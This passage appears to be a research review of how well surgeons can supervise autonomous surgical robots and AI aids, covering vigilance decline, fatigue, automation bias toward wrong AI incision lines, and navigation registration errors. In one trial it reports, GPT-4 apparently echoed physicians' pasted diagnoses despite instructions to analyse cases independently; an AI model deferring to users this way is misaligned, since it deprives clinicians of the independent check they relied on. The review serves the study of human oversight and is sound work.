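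Colleagues can also make up for a tired surgeon. If an assistant points out a bleeding vessel and the surgeon closes it, the slip never appears in the records. Many of the outcomes also depend only loosely on the surgeon's attention. Sun and colleagues, for example, counted pneumonia, heart attacks and strokes, which often depend more on the patient's health.

Working at night is also a poor measure of lost sleep, because a surgeon may treat one patient at 1 a.m. and then go to bed. *Risks of complications by attending physicians after performing nighttime procedures* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2009) therefore looked at how long surgeons and obstetricians had had to sleep. Complications were not significantly more common after night work overall, but among those procedures the rate was 6.2% when the physician had had six hours or less to sleep and 3.4% when the physician had had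 more. An average over everyone who worked at night can hide such a difference. If a tenth of the surgeons in the Ontario study had been badly impaired, and their patients' risk had risen from 22% to 27.5%, the average would have risen by only 0.55 percentage points.

*Outcomes of Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), a letter to the journal that published the Ontario study, objected that sleep loss impairs flexible thinking and planning in a crisis more than it impairs well-rehearsed responses, which are mostly what planned operations require. Taking over from a robot that has gone wrong is closer to a crisis, so we can learn little from the reassuring results for planned surgery about how a tired surgeon would handle a takeover.

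### What happens to people who only watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why radar operators on British aircraft kept missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock test he devised to imitate the monotony of a radar screen. People watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank background and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

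The same chapter reports that, across many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss occurred within the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. A robotic subtask may be over within half an hour, but much of the decline may have happened by then. This weakens the argument that surgeons should do better than the plant operators Bainbridge described because they monitor for shorter periods.

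Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to a historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). The review also describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A robot that can safely pause between cuts might allow such interruptions, but nobody seems to have tried this with surgeons.

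Psychologists disagree about what causes the missed signals. An observer may become worse at telling a signal from normal events, or may see equally well but want more evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals that the observer reports, F is the share of normal events that the observer wrongly reports, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surgeon at first catches 85% of a robot's faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of its normal movements. Later, the surgeon catches 74% and raises a false alarm on 2%. Sensitivity is about 2.7 both times, so the surgeon can still tell faults from normal movements but has become more reluctant to stop the robot.

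Many experiments have found this kind of growing reluctance. One explanation is that people start out expecting more signals than come, and then adjust. A surgeon who learns that a robot almost never fails would likewise want stronger evidence before stopping it. This is reasonable in most operations, but it makes the surgeon more likely to let a real fault pass. Surgeons might be less reluctant if they could stop and restart the robot quickly and without harm, but this would do little for a surgeon who can no longer tell a fault from normal operation.

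Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity also falls. When people raise almost no false alarms at the start, that number cannot drop much further, so a growing reluctance to report signals can look like a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop attending to the display for a while, and during these lapses they make neither correct reports nor false alarms. When researchers reanalyzed a large experiment with a method that separates these possibilities, the evidence no longer supported a loss of sensitivity and instead supported such lapses.

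Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed workload ratings, brain measurements and reports of stress, and concluded that keeping watch is demanding. Psychologists had long thought it undemanding and blamed the decline in detecting signals over time on too little stimulation. People who keep watch become less engaged and more distressed, and more so when the task is harder. A surgeon who sits back while a robot works may therefore not be resting, but this does not show that tiredness causes the missed signals. Helton and Russell (2015) set out the rival explanations, boredom and the depletion of mental resources, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that the cause remains a central problem after more than 75 years of research.

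### How far the laboratory results carry over

Hemmerich and colleagues compare keeping watch to driving on an empty highway, and more intensive attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Operating by hand is more like rush hour, because each movement has a visible result and requires another, and the work slows or stops if the surgeon's mind wanders. When a robot does the cutting, the work continues whether or not the surgeon is paying attention.

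Still, an operation is far more varied than a pointer on a blank background. In one series of experiments covered by *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their performance fell little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. In another, performance also stayed steady among people who had practiced a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. An experienced surgeon who recognizes a bad cut at a glance may have the same advantage, at least with familiar kinds of error.

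Other experiments suggest that a surgeon supervising a robot could do worse than the people in the laboratory, because people generally detect fewer signals when signals are rarer. Classic vigilance tasks often had about 30 signals an hour. In an experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours. It had ten signals every half hour, and people still took longer to notice them as the session went on. A surgical robot would have to fail much less often than that to be used on patients.

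### Mental strain at the robot console

Most research on surgeons at the console concerns teleoperation. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the console reduces strain on the arms but keeps mental demand high for more of the operation than keyhole surgery does. If so, a surgeon may already be mentally tired when an autonomous subtask begins.

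In *Multimodal physiological correlates of surgeon stress in live robot-assisted surgery*, Wei, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) recorded brain, muscle and heart signals from seven urologists, each during one da Vinci operation. Within five days, the surgeons watched the video of their own operation, marked the moments when their stress had changed and rated it. Higher stress ratings were associated with a faster heartbeat, tenser shoulders and a shift toward faster brain rhythms. Many of the three-minute recordings overlapped. When the team analysed only those that did not overlap, none of the associations was statistically significant, though all remained in the same direction.

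Even a reliable measure of stress would be an uncertain guide to a supervisor's attention. A surgeon struggling with a difficult dissection is stressed and paying close attention, while one who has stopped following the robot may be calm.

A robot might reduce the effects of tiredness. In *Can robotic assistance mitigate the negative impact of sleep deprivation* (2025), participants joined tiny vessels by hand and with a robot. Those who had slept badly found the manual work more demanding and frustrating, but sleep made no significant difference to ratings of the robotic work. But none of the participants had used a surgical robot before, and they generally rated the robotic work as harder, so its difficulty may have masked any effect of sleep.

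Researchers have also begun to test robots that act autonomously during surgery. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a robot control the camera during two kidney removals in pigs and a human assistant control it during a third. Average workload ratings were lower with the robot. In one operation, the robot misidentified a swollen bowel as other tissue and moved the camera against it, dirtying the lens. People had to step in four times during that operation. The study did not measure how quickly the surgeon noticed such errors. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), which covers robotic assistants more broadly, also mostly lists effects on workload, operating time and comfort.

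### Anesthesiologists as watchers

Of the staff in the operating room, anesthesiologists come closest to being professional supervisors of a process. They intervene when needed, but *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* notes that quieter periods can make up as much as 40% of a routine case. In *Anesthesia personnel's visual attention regarding patient monitoring*, a simulation study with eye tracking, staff looked at the patient monitor about 31% of the time. In critical situations they glanced at it more often, but their total viewing time did not rise significantly.

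*Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment with 31 certified anesthesiologists and 46 medical students, whose only task was to watch a video of bowel surgery on a simulated patient and report anything abnormal. Only 13 of the anesthesiologists (42%) noticed the patient's head move, compared with 38 of the students (83%). Seven anesthesiologists (23%) and 18 students (39%) noticed a leaking catheter, a difference that could be due to chance.

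This probably happened because the anesthesiologists concentrated on the heart and breathing, where they had learned from experience to expect trouble. Missing something in plain view because attention is elsewhere is called inattentional blindness, and it can happen in the first minute of a watch. An experienced surgeon could quickly spot the errors that human surgeons make and still overlook one that only a robot would make. However, the participants were watching a video and could do nothing for the patient, so they may have paid less attention than they would in an operating room.

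### What a direct test would need

No study appears to have measured a surgeon's vigilance while an autonomous robot works. Such a study would need experienced surgeons, because novices know less about how a good cut looks and, if the anesthesia experiment is a guide, may look for different things. It would also have to last as long as real surgery. Ideally, the surgeon would operate by hand for an hour or two before the robot took over, so that the study measured fatigue and the vigilance decrement together. Researchers can't plant faults in an operation on a patient, so the study would need a simulator or animal tissue.

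The hardest requirement for a study to meet is that faults be rare. If the robot fails every few minutes, surgeons will expect failures and catch more of them than they would in practice. But if each surgeon meets only one fault, each provides only one result, so the study needs far more surgeons than the 18 in the Berlin and Leipzig test of a drill that only warns. Suppose surgeons catch 85% of faults early in a watch and 75% later. A study that gave one group an early fault and another group a late one would need about 250 surgeons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

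Timing each response would yield more information than counting hits and misses. In the older vigilance experiments, people took longer to react as they began to miss more signals. A short attention test before and after the operation would be easier to arrange. *Body mass index (BMI) and forensic autopsy* (2026) describes using five minutes of Mackworth's clock test before and after an autopsy. But a surgeon whose attention lapses while the robot is cutting may be fully alert again by the time the second test begins.

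The study should also count how often surgeons stop the robot when nothing is wrong, since otherwise it could not distinguish poor detection from reluctance to intervene. Some surgeons should perform the same step by teleoperation, with comparable problems arising during it. Without that comparison, a decline over the session could be due to the fatigue of any long operation rather than to supervising the robot.

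## Surgeons judging wrong AI incision lines

A rested, attentive surgeon can still approve a bad cut. In an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026, Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues tested this by showing surgeons incision lines supposedly suggested by an AI. Some of the lines were wrong, and the surgeons accepted most of the wrong ones.

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons, gives the study's design and main results. The study involved 19 surgeons and 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The overlays on the frames were mock-ups, not the output of a working AI.

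The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time. The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 123 acceptances out of 160 correct overlays, which makes 231 judgments in total.

Surgeons who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right in 160 of the 231 cases, or 69.3%. The surgeons' review lowered accuracy slightly, because they rejected 37 correct overlays and only 28 wrong ones. But accuracy counts both errors equally, even though rejecting a correct overlay only takes a little time and following a wrong one could mean cutting the main bile duct. The review did remove some of the danger, since 26% of the overlays the surgeons accepted were wrong, compared with 31% of all overlays.

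### Separating poor discrimination from willingness to accept

Acceptance rates depend both on how well surgeons can tell a good line from a bad one and on how willing they are to accept lines in general. Signal detection theory can separate the two, just as vigilance researchers use it to tell missed signals from reluctance to report them.

The theory assumes that each overlay gives the surgeon an impression of how right it looks. Correct lines look better on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong lines look better than some correct ones. Plotted on a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct lines and one for wrong lines. The surgeon sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and accepts every line that looks better than that. Two numbers then describe the surgeon. The sensitivity, d′, is again z(H) − z(F), where H is now the share of correct lines that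 the surgeon accepts and F is the share of wrong lines that the surgeon accepts. On the graph, it is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0. The second number is the criterion:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The criterion measures how far a person's threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks. It is 0 for someone with no bias and negative for someone biased toward accepting.

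For the surgeons, z(0.769) is 0.736 and z(0.606) is 0.269. This gives a d′ of about 0.47 and a c of about −0.50, so they were weak at telling correct lines from wrong ones and leaned toward accepting both. Someone with that d′ who saw a correct line and a wrong line side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time.

The same model can estimate what would happen if the surgeons stopped favoring acceptance but were no better at telling correct lines from wrong ones.

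| | Correct lines accepted | Wrong lines accepted | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeons | 77% | 61% | 65% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Same d′, no lean (c = 0) | 59% | 41% | 59% |

Without their tendency to accept the AI's lines, surgeons would accept a third fewer wrong lines, but they would also reject four in ten of the correct ones. Warning surgeons to be more skeptical changes only how readily they accept a line. To catch more wrong lines without rejecting more correct ones, they would have to get better at telling the two apart, which might require a clearer view of the anatomy or more information about how the AI chose the line.

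Some lean toward accepting was reasonable, since correct overlays outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. In the model, a surgeon who sees a line that looks equally typical of correct and wrong overlays should accept it unless following a wrong line is more than 160/71, or about 2.25, times as bad as rejecting a correct one. During a real gallbladder removal, a wrong cut can easily be much worse than that, so surgeons should lean toward rejecting. In a test with no patient, someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible should have accepted even more lines than these surgeons did.

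These values of d′ and c are rough because they pool all 19 surgeons. Suppose one surgeon accepts 96% of correct lines and 77% of wrong ones, while a more cautious colleague accepts 60% and 23%. Each has a d′ of about 1.0, but their average rates, 78% and 50%, give a d′ of only 0.77. Pooling people with different thresholds makes them look worse at telling the lines apart than they are. The sample is also small. Even if all 231 judgments were independent, the data would be consistent with a d′ from about 0.1 to 0.8, and judgments by the same surgeon or on the same frame are not independent.

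### Whether the overlays misled the surgeons

Accepting a wrong line shows automation bias only if the surgeon would have chosen a better one without the overlay. Some of the frames may have been hard to judge. The surgeons also rejected 23% of the correct lines, so they often either could not tell where to cut or disagreed with whoever had decided which lines were correct.

The reported figures show that surgeons were poor at identifying wrong lines, but not how much of this the overlays caused. A direct answer would require the surgeons to have marked their own cuts on the same frames before seeing any overlay. The first of the experiment's two phases may have done this, but the newsletter STITCHES does not describe it. STITCHES also does not give the surgeons' unaided accuracy or any breakdown by experience or confidence.

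*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared pathologists' judgments with and without AI advice. The 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The team counted automation bias only when an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This happened at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies. The experts' overall performance improved with the AI.

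The pathologists' 7% leaves out every case in which the expert was already wrong, whereas the surgeons' 61% includes such cases, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. As an illustration, if the same ratio held for the gallbladder frames, surgeons who went wrong 61% of the time with a bad overlay would have gone wrong about 48% of the time without one. Most of the errors would then be due to the difficulty of the task, but the overlays would have raised the error rate by about 13 percentage points.

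AI advice can also do harm by confirming a mistake the surgeon has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes findings that physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and that such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. A surgeon about to cut in the wrong place might otherwise have looked again, but a matching line on the screen removes the reason to. A count of correct judgments overturned by AI advice does not include these cases.

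Counting acceptances also misses partial influence. An incision line has a position, so a surgeon can reject the AI's line and still cut closer to it than they otherwise would have. Researchers measure this pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − initial choice) / (advice − initial choice)

If the AI's line is 10 millimeters from where the surgeon first meant to cut, and the surgeon moves the cut 4 millimeters toward it, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.4. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice. In a related analysis of their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. Moving toward advice is sensible when the adviser is good, but if the AI's line is wrong near a bile duct, moving a few millimeters toward it may be enough to cause harm.

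### Experience and confidence

Evidence from other specialties suggests that experience may help surgeons resist bad lines, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

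*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller breast imaging simulation with 20 residents, found a much stronger effect of training. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher level of training, but this figure needs confirmation in a larger group.

The pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, as did those with more professional experience. However, pathologists relied on it more when they felt confident while using it. A surgeon's certainty after seeing an overlay is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it, because the certainty may come from the overlay.

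Time pressure did not make the pathologists switch to wrong answers more often, but when they did switch, their answers were further from the truth. This could matter for a surgeon who has to judge a robot's next cut while a patient is bleeding.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons assessed answers from five language models to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their assessments. They changed 7.6% of ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.6% from disapproval to approval. Leon and colleagues took this as a sign that surgeons had accepted plausible but incorrect reasoning. If surgeons approved most answers at first, they had more approvals to withdraw, which may explain part of the imbalance. Some surgeons may also have deferred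 to the experts' answers.

### From a still frame to a working robot

Approving a line on a still frame resembles only part of a supervising surgeon's work. It is most like checking the planned path before bone milling and either approving it or sending it back, so the experiment is relevant to that decision even though the anatomy is different. The experiment is much less relevant to monitoring a robot that is already cutting, because the surgeon first has to notice that a decision is needed. The overlay in the experiment drew attention to itself, so the surgeons could not miss it.

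Surgeons judging a still frame also have less evidence than they would in an operation, where they have seen the dissection up to that point and can pull the tissue aside to look behind it. The extra evidence might raise d′ considerably. But a working robot may finish the cut while the surgeon is still thinking, which can't happen with a still frame. The experiment also had no patient whom a mistake could hurt, which may have made the surgeons less careful. Nor was there a real AI whose record could raise or lower their trust.

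Nearly a third of the overlays were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate from a robot in clinical use. If only one line in 100 were wrong and surgeons kept accepting lines at the same rates, they would reject about 23 good lines and 0.4 bad ones in every 100, so only about one rejection in 59 would be justified. Surgeons would soon tire of this and accept more lines, so their acceptance of wrong lines could well be higher in practice than in the experiment. The same problem would arise with any fault that is rare and hard to see, such as a slightly misaligned navigation system.

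The surgeons rejected 39% of the wrong lines. For a surgeon supervising a robot, that figure would be an upper limit on the rescue rate, but the experiment does not justify applying it to any actual robot. Lawmakers who count a surgeon's approval as a safeguard would need a figure measured with the robot in question.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 physicians, who diagnosed written cases using a customized version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Forty-three physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, while 27 could use the AI from the start. Graders scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

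Physicians scored 75% unaided, 82% when they decided first and then saw the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The gap of about three points between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better. So in this trial, deciding first did not improve scores compared with seeing the AI's answer first, and may have lowered them.

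That result makes sense if the AI is usually right. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group of physicians, so being swayed by it was mostly an advantage. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial could not show whether deciding first protects people from it. Among physicians who decided first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. This shows that deciding first does not always stop people from changing a better answer to a worse one.

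The trial also had a flaw that may have made the AI less useful as a check on the physician's opinion. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the AI, which appears to have followed them despite instructions to analyze the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

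Surgeons could do the equivalent by drawing their own line on the image, keeping it hidden from the AI, and then measuring how far apart the two lines are. A large gap would prompt a closer look, and the surgeon's unaided choices would also provide the baseline for measuring automation bias. This is practical when the surgeon approves one plan before the robot starts, but not when the robot computes each movement from the camera image, because the surgeon would also have to plan every movement, leaving little reason to use the robot.

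### Changing what the surgeon sees

Another approach is to show how reliable each suggestion is. The closest test in surgery is *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a preprint from June 2026. Seventy clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery began the exercise, and 64 finished it. They outlined the sella, the hollow in the skull that holds the pituitary gland, on six clips of operations through the nose, first alone and then with an AI outline available. Half also got an explanation of the model and a label showing how reliable each outline was.

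The AI improved the clinicians' outlines overall. When the AI performed worst, clinicians who had the labels and explanation rated their trust in it at 3.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.67 for the others. When it performed best, trust was the same in both groups. Lower trust did not make the outlines significantly more accurate, but it was associated with less variation between clinicians on the clips where the AI was inaccurate. Labels also work only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, and a high-confidence label on a bad line could make matters worse.

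Explanations have a more mixed record. A review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that they can increase trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several explanation formats with 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who got a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI.

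When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time if it topped a list of five possibilities and 30.4% if it came with step-by-step reasoning. Those who got a plain diagnosis without a real explanation followed it 30.6% of the time when it was wrong. Radiologists were therefore no better at rejecting wrong advice with the reasoning than with a plain diagnosis, and the list seems to have made them worse.

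The AI was also wrong on different cases in different formats, which confounds the comparison. Its step-by-step answers were right in 80% of cases, while the first item on its lists was right in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI did equally well in every format, step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage. That analysis left out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most, but it suggests that some of the benefit came from better advice rather than better checking.

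The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. A surgeon who rejects an incision line usually has to find a better one, while accepting it takes only a moment. If the robot keeps cutting unless someone stops it, accepting takes no effort. Requiring the surgeon to confirm each cut would make accepting take some effort too, but after a hundred good cuts in a row, the surgeon may confirm the next one without much thought.

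## Checking surgical navigation that may be wrong

Surgical navigation is harder to check than an incision line on a camera image, which a surgeon can compare with the tissue underneath, because surgeons use navigation to find things they cannot see, such as the inside of a vertebra or an artery behind a thin wall of bone. Its accuracy depends on how well registration has lined up the scans with the patient.

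### How a registration goes wrong

Before the operation, the team takes a CT scan and marks a target in it, which gives the target a set of coordinates in the scan. The robot needs to know where the same point lies in the operating room, where the patient may be lying at a different angle. Registration supplies the conversion:

position in the room = R × (position in the scan) + t

R is a rotation and t is a shift. To find them, the team locates the same few points in the scan and on the patient. With ROBODOC, these points are the pins in the leg, while a sinus surgeon may touch landmarks on the face with a tracked pointer. The software then finds the rotation and shift that bring the two sets of points closest together. Another method, 2D/3D registration, uses X-rays taken during the operation. The software turns and moves the CT scan until a simulated X-ray of it matches the real one. After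 either kind of registration, the system usually tracks a marker attached to the patient so it can update the conversion if the patient moves.

If the software gets the rotation wrong by 2 degrees (0.035 radians), the error at any point is roughly 0.035 times that point's distance from the center of the rotation. A landmark 15 millimeters from the center is off by only half a millimeter, but a target 100 millimeters away is off by 3.5 millimeters. A surgeon who tests the navigation by touching the landmarks again may therefore find a nearly perfect match even though the deep target is well out of place.

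A precise robot cannot make up for a registration error. If its arm is accurate to a tenth of a millimeter but the registration is off by 3.5 millimeters, it will cut about 3.5 millimeters from the planned spot. The screen uses the same registration, so the error isn't visible there. Safety boundaries are misplaced too. With such an error, the self-stopping drill in Leipzig would have stopped at the edge of the wrong region. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that surgeons recognize slight misalignments from experience and compensate for them. Current robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the registration.

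A registration that is accurate at the start can also become inaccurate later. For *A qualitative human factors investigation of the impact of intraoperative CT-based navigation*, Lamé, Gaoua and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 staff members at a French hospital about navigation in spine surgery. Surgeons mentioned the risk of "drift", a loss of accuracy that occurs when, for example, someone accidentally moves the reference frame on the patient. Many of the staff had received no formal training on the equipment. The surgeons in the German survey who did not recheck their navigation during long operations could easily miss drift.

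Senior surgeons at the French hospital also used the navigation screen to supervise residents. One said it showed exactly which way a resident's instrument was pointing in the vertebra, which was hard to judge by eye. These surgeons were in much the same position as someone supervising a robot. If the reference frame had moved, the screen could have shown a misplaced screw as well placed.

### Three ways to miss the error

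Surgeons sometimes miss a navigation error because of automation bias, which leads them to trust the display over the anatomy. Compulsory checks might reduce this. At other times, neither the anatomy nor the display provides enough information to reveal the error, so even a careful and skeptical surgeon would miss it. Surgeons then need better information, such as a second way of measuring the instrument's position.

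A display can also distract the surgeon from something else in plain view, even when the display is correct, and the best remedy may be to show less. All three failures can look the same after an accident, since the surgeon missed something and the patient was harmed, but experiments can better distinguish them.

### Accepting or rejecting an alignment

A group at Johns Hopkins University has studied how well people recognize a bad 2D/3D registration. *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge alignments differently when a robot is about to act on their answer. The researchers recruited 21 volunteers from a university and analyzed the results of 18, whose average age was about 24.

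The task imitated an operation in which a surgeon guides a needle into a vertebra. Participants saw an X-ray, clicked to lay the software's alignment over it, accepted or rejected the alignment, and rated their confidence. All 18 practiced on six cases in an office. Half then judged six more there, and their answers only brought up a message on the screen. The other half judged six more in a mock operating room with a draped dummy patient and a robotic arm holding a surgical wire. When they accepted an alignment, the arm moved as though inserting a needle.

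| Average | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Clicks | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Rating of how much the decisions mattered | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Increase in NASA-TLX workload since practice | 16.6 | 7.6 |

The study found statistically significant differences between the two rooms in clicks, workload, how much the decisions seemed to matter and how careful participants felt they had to be, but not in accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. Participants in the two rooms were about equally confident and felt about equally responsible.

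The averages imply that roughly half of the alignments were wrong, so someone who accepted all of them would have been right about half the time. Participants did better than that, but not well enough to protect a patient. The paper does not define sensitivity, which could mean the share of good alignments that people accepted or the share of bad ones that they rejected. Depending on the definition, participants accepted 23% or 30% of the bad alignments in the mock operating room, and 17% or 43% in the office.

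The measure d′ is the same on both readings, about 1.3 in the mock operating room and 1.1 in the office. These participants could tell good alignments from bad ones to some extent, but clicking twice as much did not make them clearly better at it. Cho and colleagues think the task was too hard without further help. If they are right, the main problem was that people could not see the error, and telling them to be more careful would not have solved it.

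The experiment is too small to establish this. With nine people in each group, the results are consistent with the mock operating room raising accuracy by about 20 percentage points or lowering it by 14. Each person judged only six test cases, so one lucky guess raised a score by 17 points. The scores varied no more than they would by luck alone, so they cannot show whether some people were better at the task than others.

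The room's effects on effort are also less certain than they look. The team excluded participants whose answers to a question about being in a simulated operating room with an active robot did not match their assigned room. This could have removed people who found the mock operating room unconvincing, which would exaggerate its effect. The group that moved there also had to adjust to a new place and a moving machine, while the other group returned to a familiar office. Both the novelty and the sense of higher stakes could have raised workload. However, four of the team's 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and fewer than one would be expected by chance alone.

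These results don't give an error rate for surgeons, who know what a vertebra should look like on an X-ray and can also draw on the feel of the bone and the earlier part of the operation. But the experiment suggests that desk studies, including the one with AI incision lines, may underestimate how hard people try when a robot will act on their decision.

In 2023, the same group had asked people to judge alignments of the pelvis shown with several styles of overlay. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough for their judgments to serve as a check. Performance on vertebrae was similar, so the difficulty does not seem specific to one bone or one style of overlay.

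### Helping surgeons verify the robot

Software might detect errors that people cannot see. A 2026 review by Cho and colleagues describes an automatic check of 2D/3D registration that failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the application it was designed for. Such a check could still be useful alongside a surgeon. Suppose the software misses 6% of bad alignments and the surgeon misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, about 2% will get past both. But a blurred X-ray may cause both to miss the same error. If the surgeon misses every error that the software misses, the surgeon's check adds nothing and 6% still get through.

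Another approach is to show surgeons how uncertain a registration is. In a separate study, the Johns Hopkins group compared measures of this uncertainty with the registration's actual accuracy. Other researchers have mapped how uncertainty varies across the operating area during the simulated removal of a brain tumor. Such a map is more useful than a single score because a registration can be good near the landmarks and poor at the target. The map could still mislead a surgeon if the software had aligned the scan with the wrong vertebra, because neighboring vertebrae look alike and the match might seem excellent.

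Augmented reality, which draws computer graphics over the surgeon's view, has helped people line up virtual and real objects in three dimensions. The review reports less progress with 2D/3D registration, where the surgeon must judge a three-dimensional position from flat X-rays. Researchers are developing simulations that would let a surgeon preview the robot's movements. A preview could reveal a bad plan, but if it uses the same registration as the robot, it will look right even when that registration is wrong.

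One system for drilling screw holes in the spine combined augmented reality, force feedback and software that models where the surgeon is looking. It outperformed both a person working alone and a robot working alone. The surgeon shared control of the drill, so the result may not carry over to a surgeon who only watches.

### What a correct display can hide

Many of these aids show the surgeon more information, which can have a drawback. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) had surgeons and trainees steer an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target point in a cadaver. The team randomly assigned 15 to an augmented-reality view, with outlines of the anatomy drawn over the video, and 17 to the plain video. The team did not tell them that there was also a stray screw and a serious surgical complication near the target.

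| | With the overlay | Plain video |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed the screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 |
| Median distance from the target | 2.1 mm | 4.1 mm |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The overlay made participants about twice as accurate and did not mislead anyone about where the target was. They missed the complication because their attention was elsewhere, like the anesthesiologists who overlooked a patient's moving head. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. Even if none of 15 people notice something, the true detection rate could be as high as about 18%.

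Of the 17 people who used plain video, 10 also missed the complication. The exercise may have made everyone less observant than they would be in an operation, because they had a target to reach and no patient to worry about. But the groups had the same task, so this would not explain the large gap between them.

The result matters for supervised autonomy because an overlay of the robot's planned path is an obvious way to help a surgeon check it. A surgeon watching the cutter follow a colored line could miss bleeding a centimeter away. But a supervisor does not have to steer, which might leave more attention for the surroundings. As a compromise, the system could show the overlay while the surgeon approves the alignment and hide it while the robot works, but the surgeon would then find it harder to notice the tool leaving its path.

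### The TruDi reports

The best-known case of navigation that may have misled surgeons in real operations involves the TruDi Navigation System rather than a robot. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. Reuters investigated what followed and published its findings in February 2026, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

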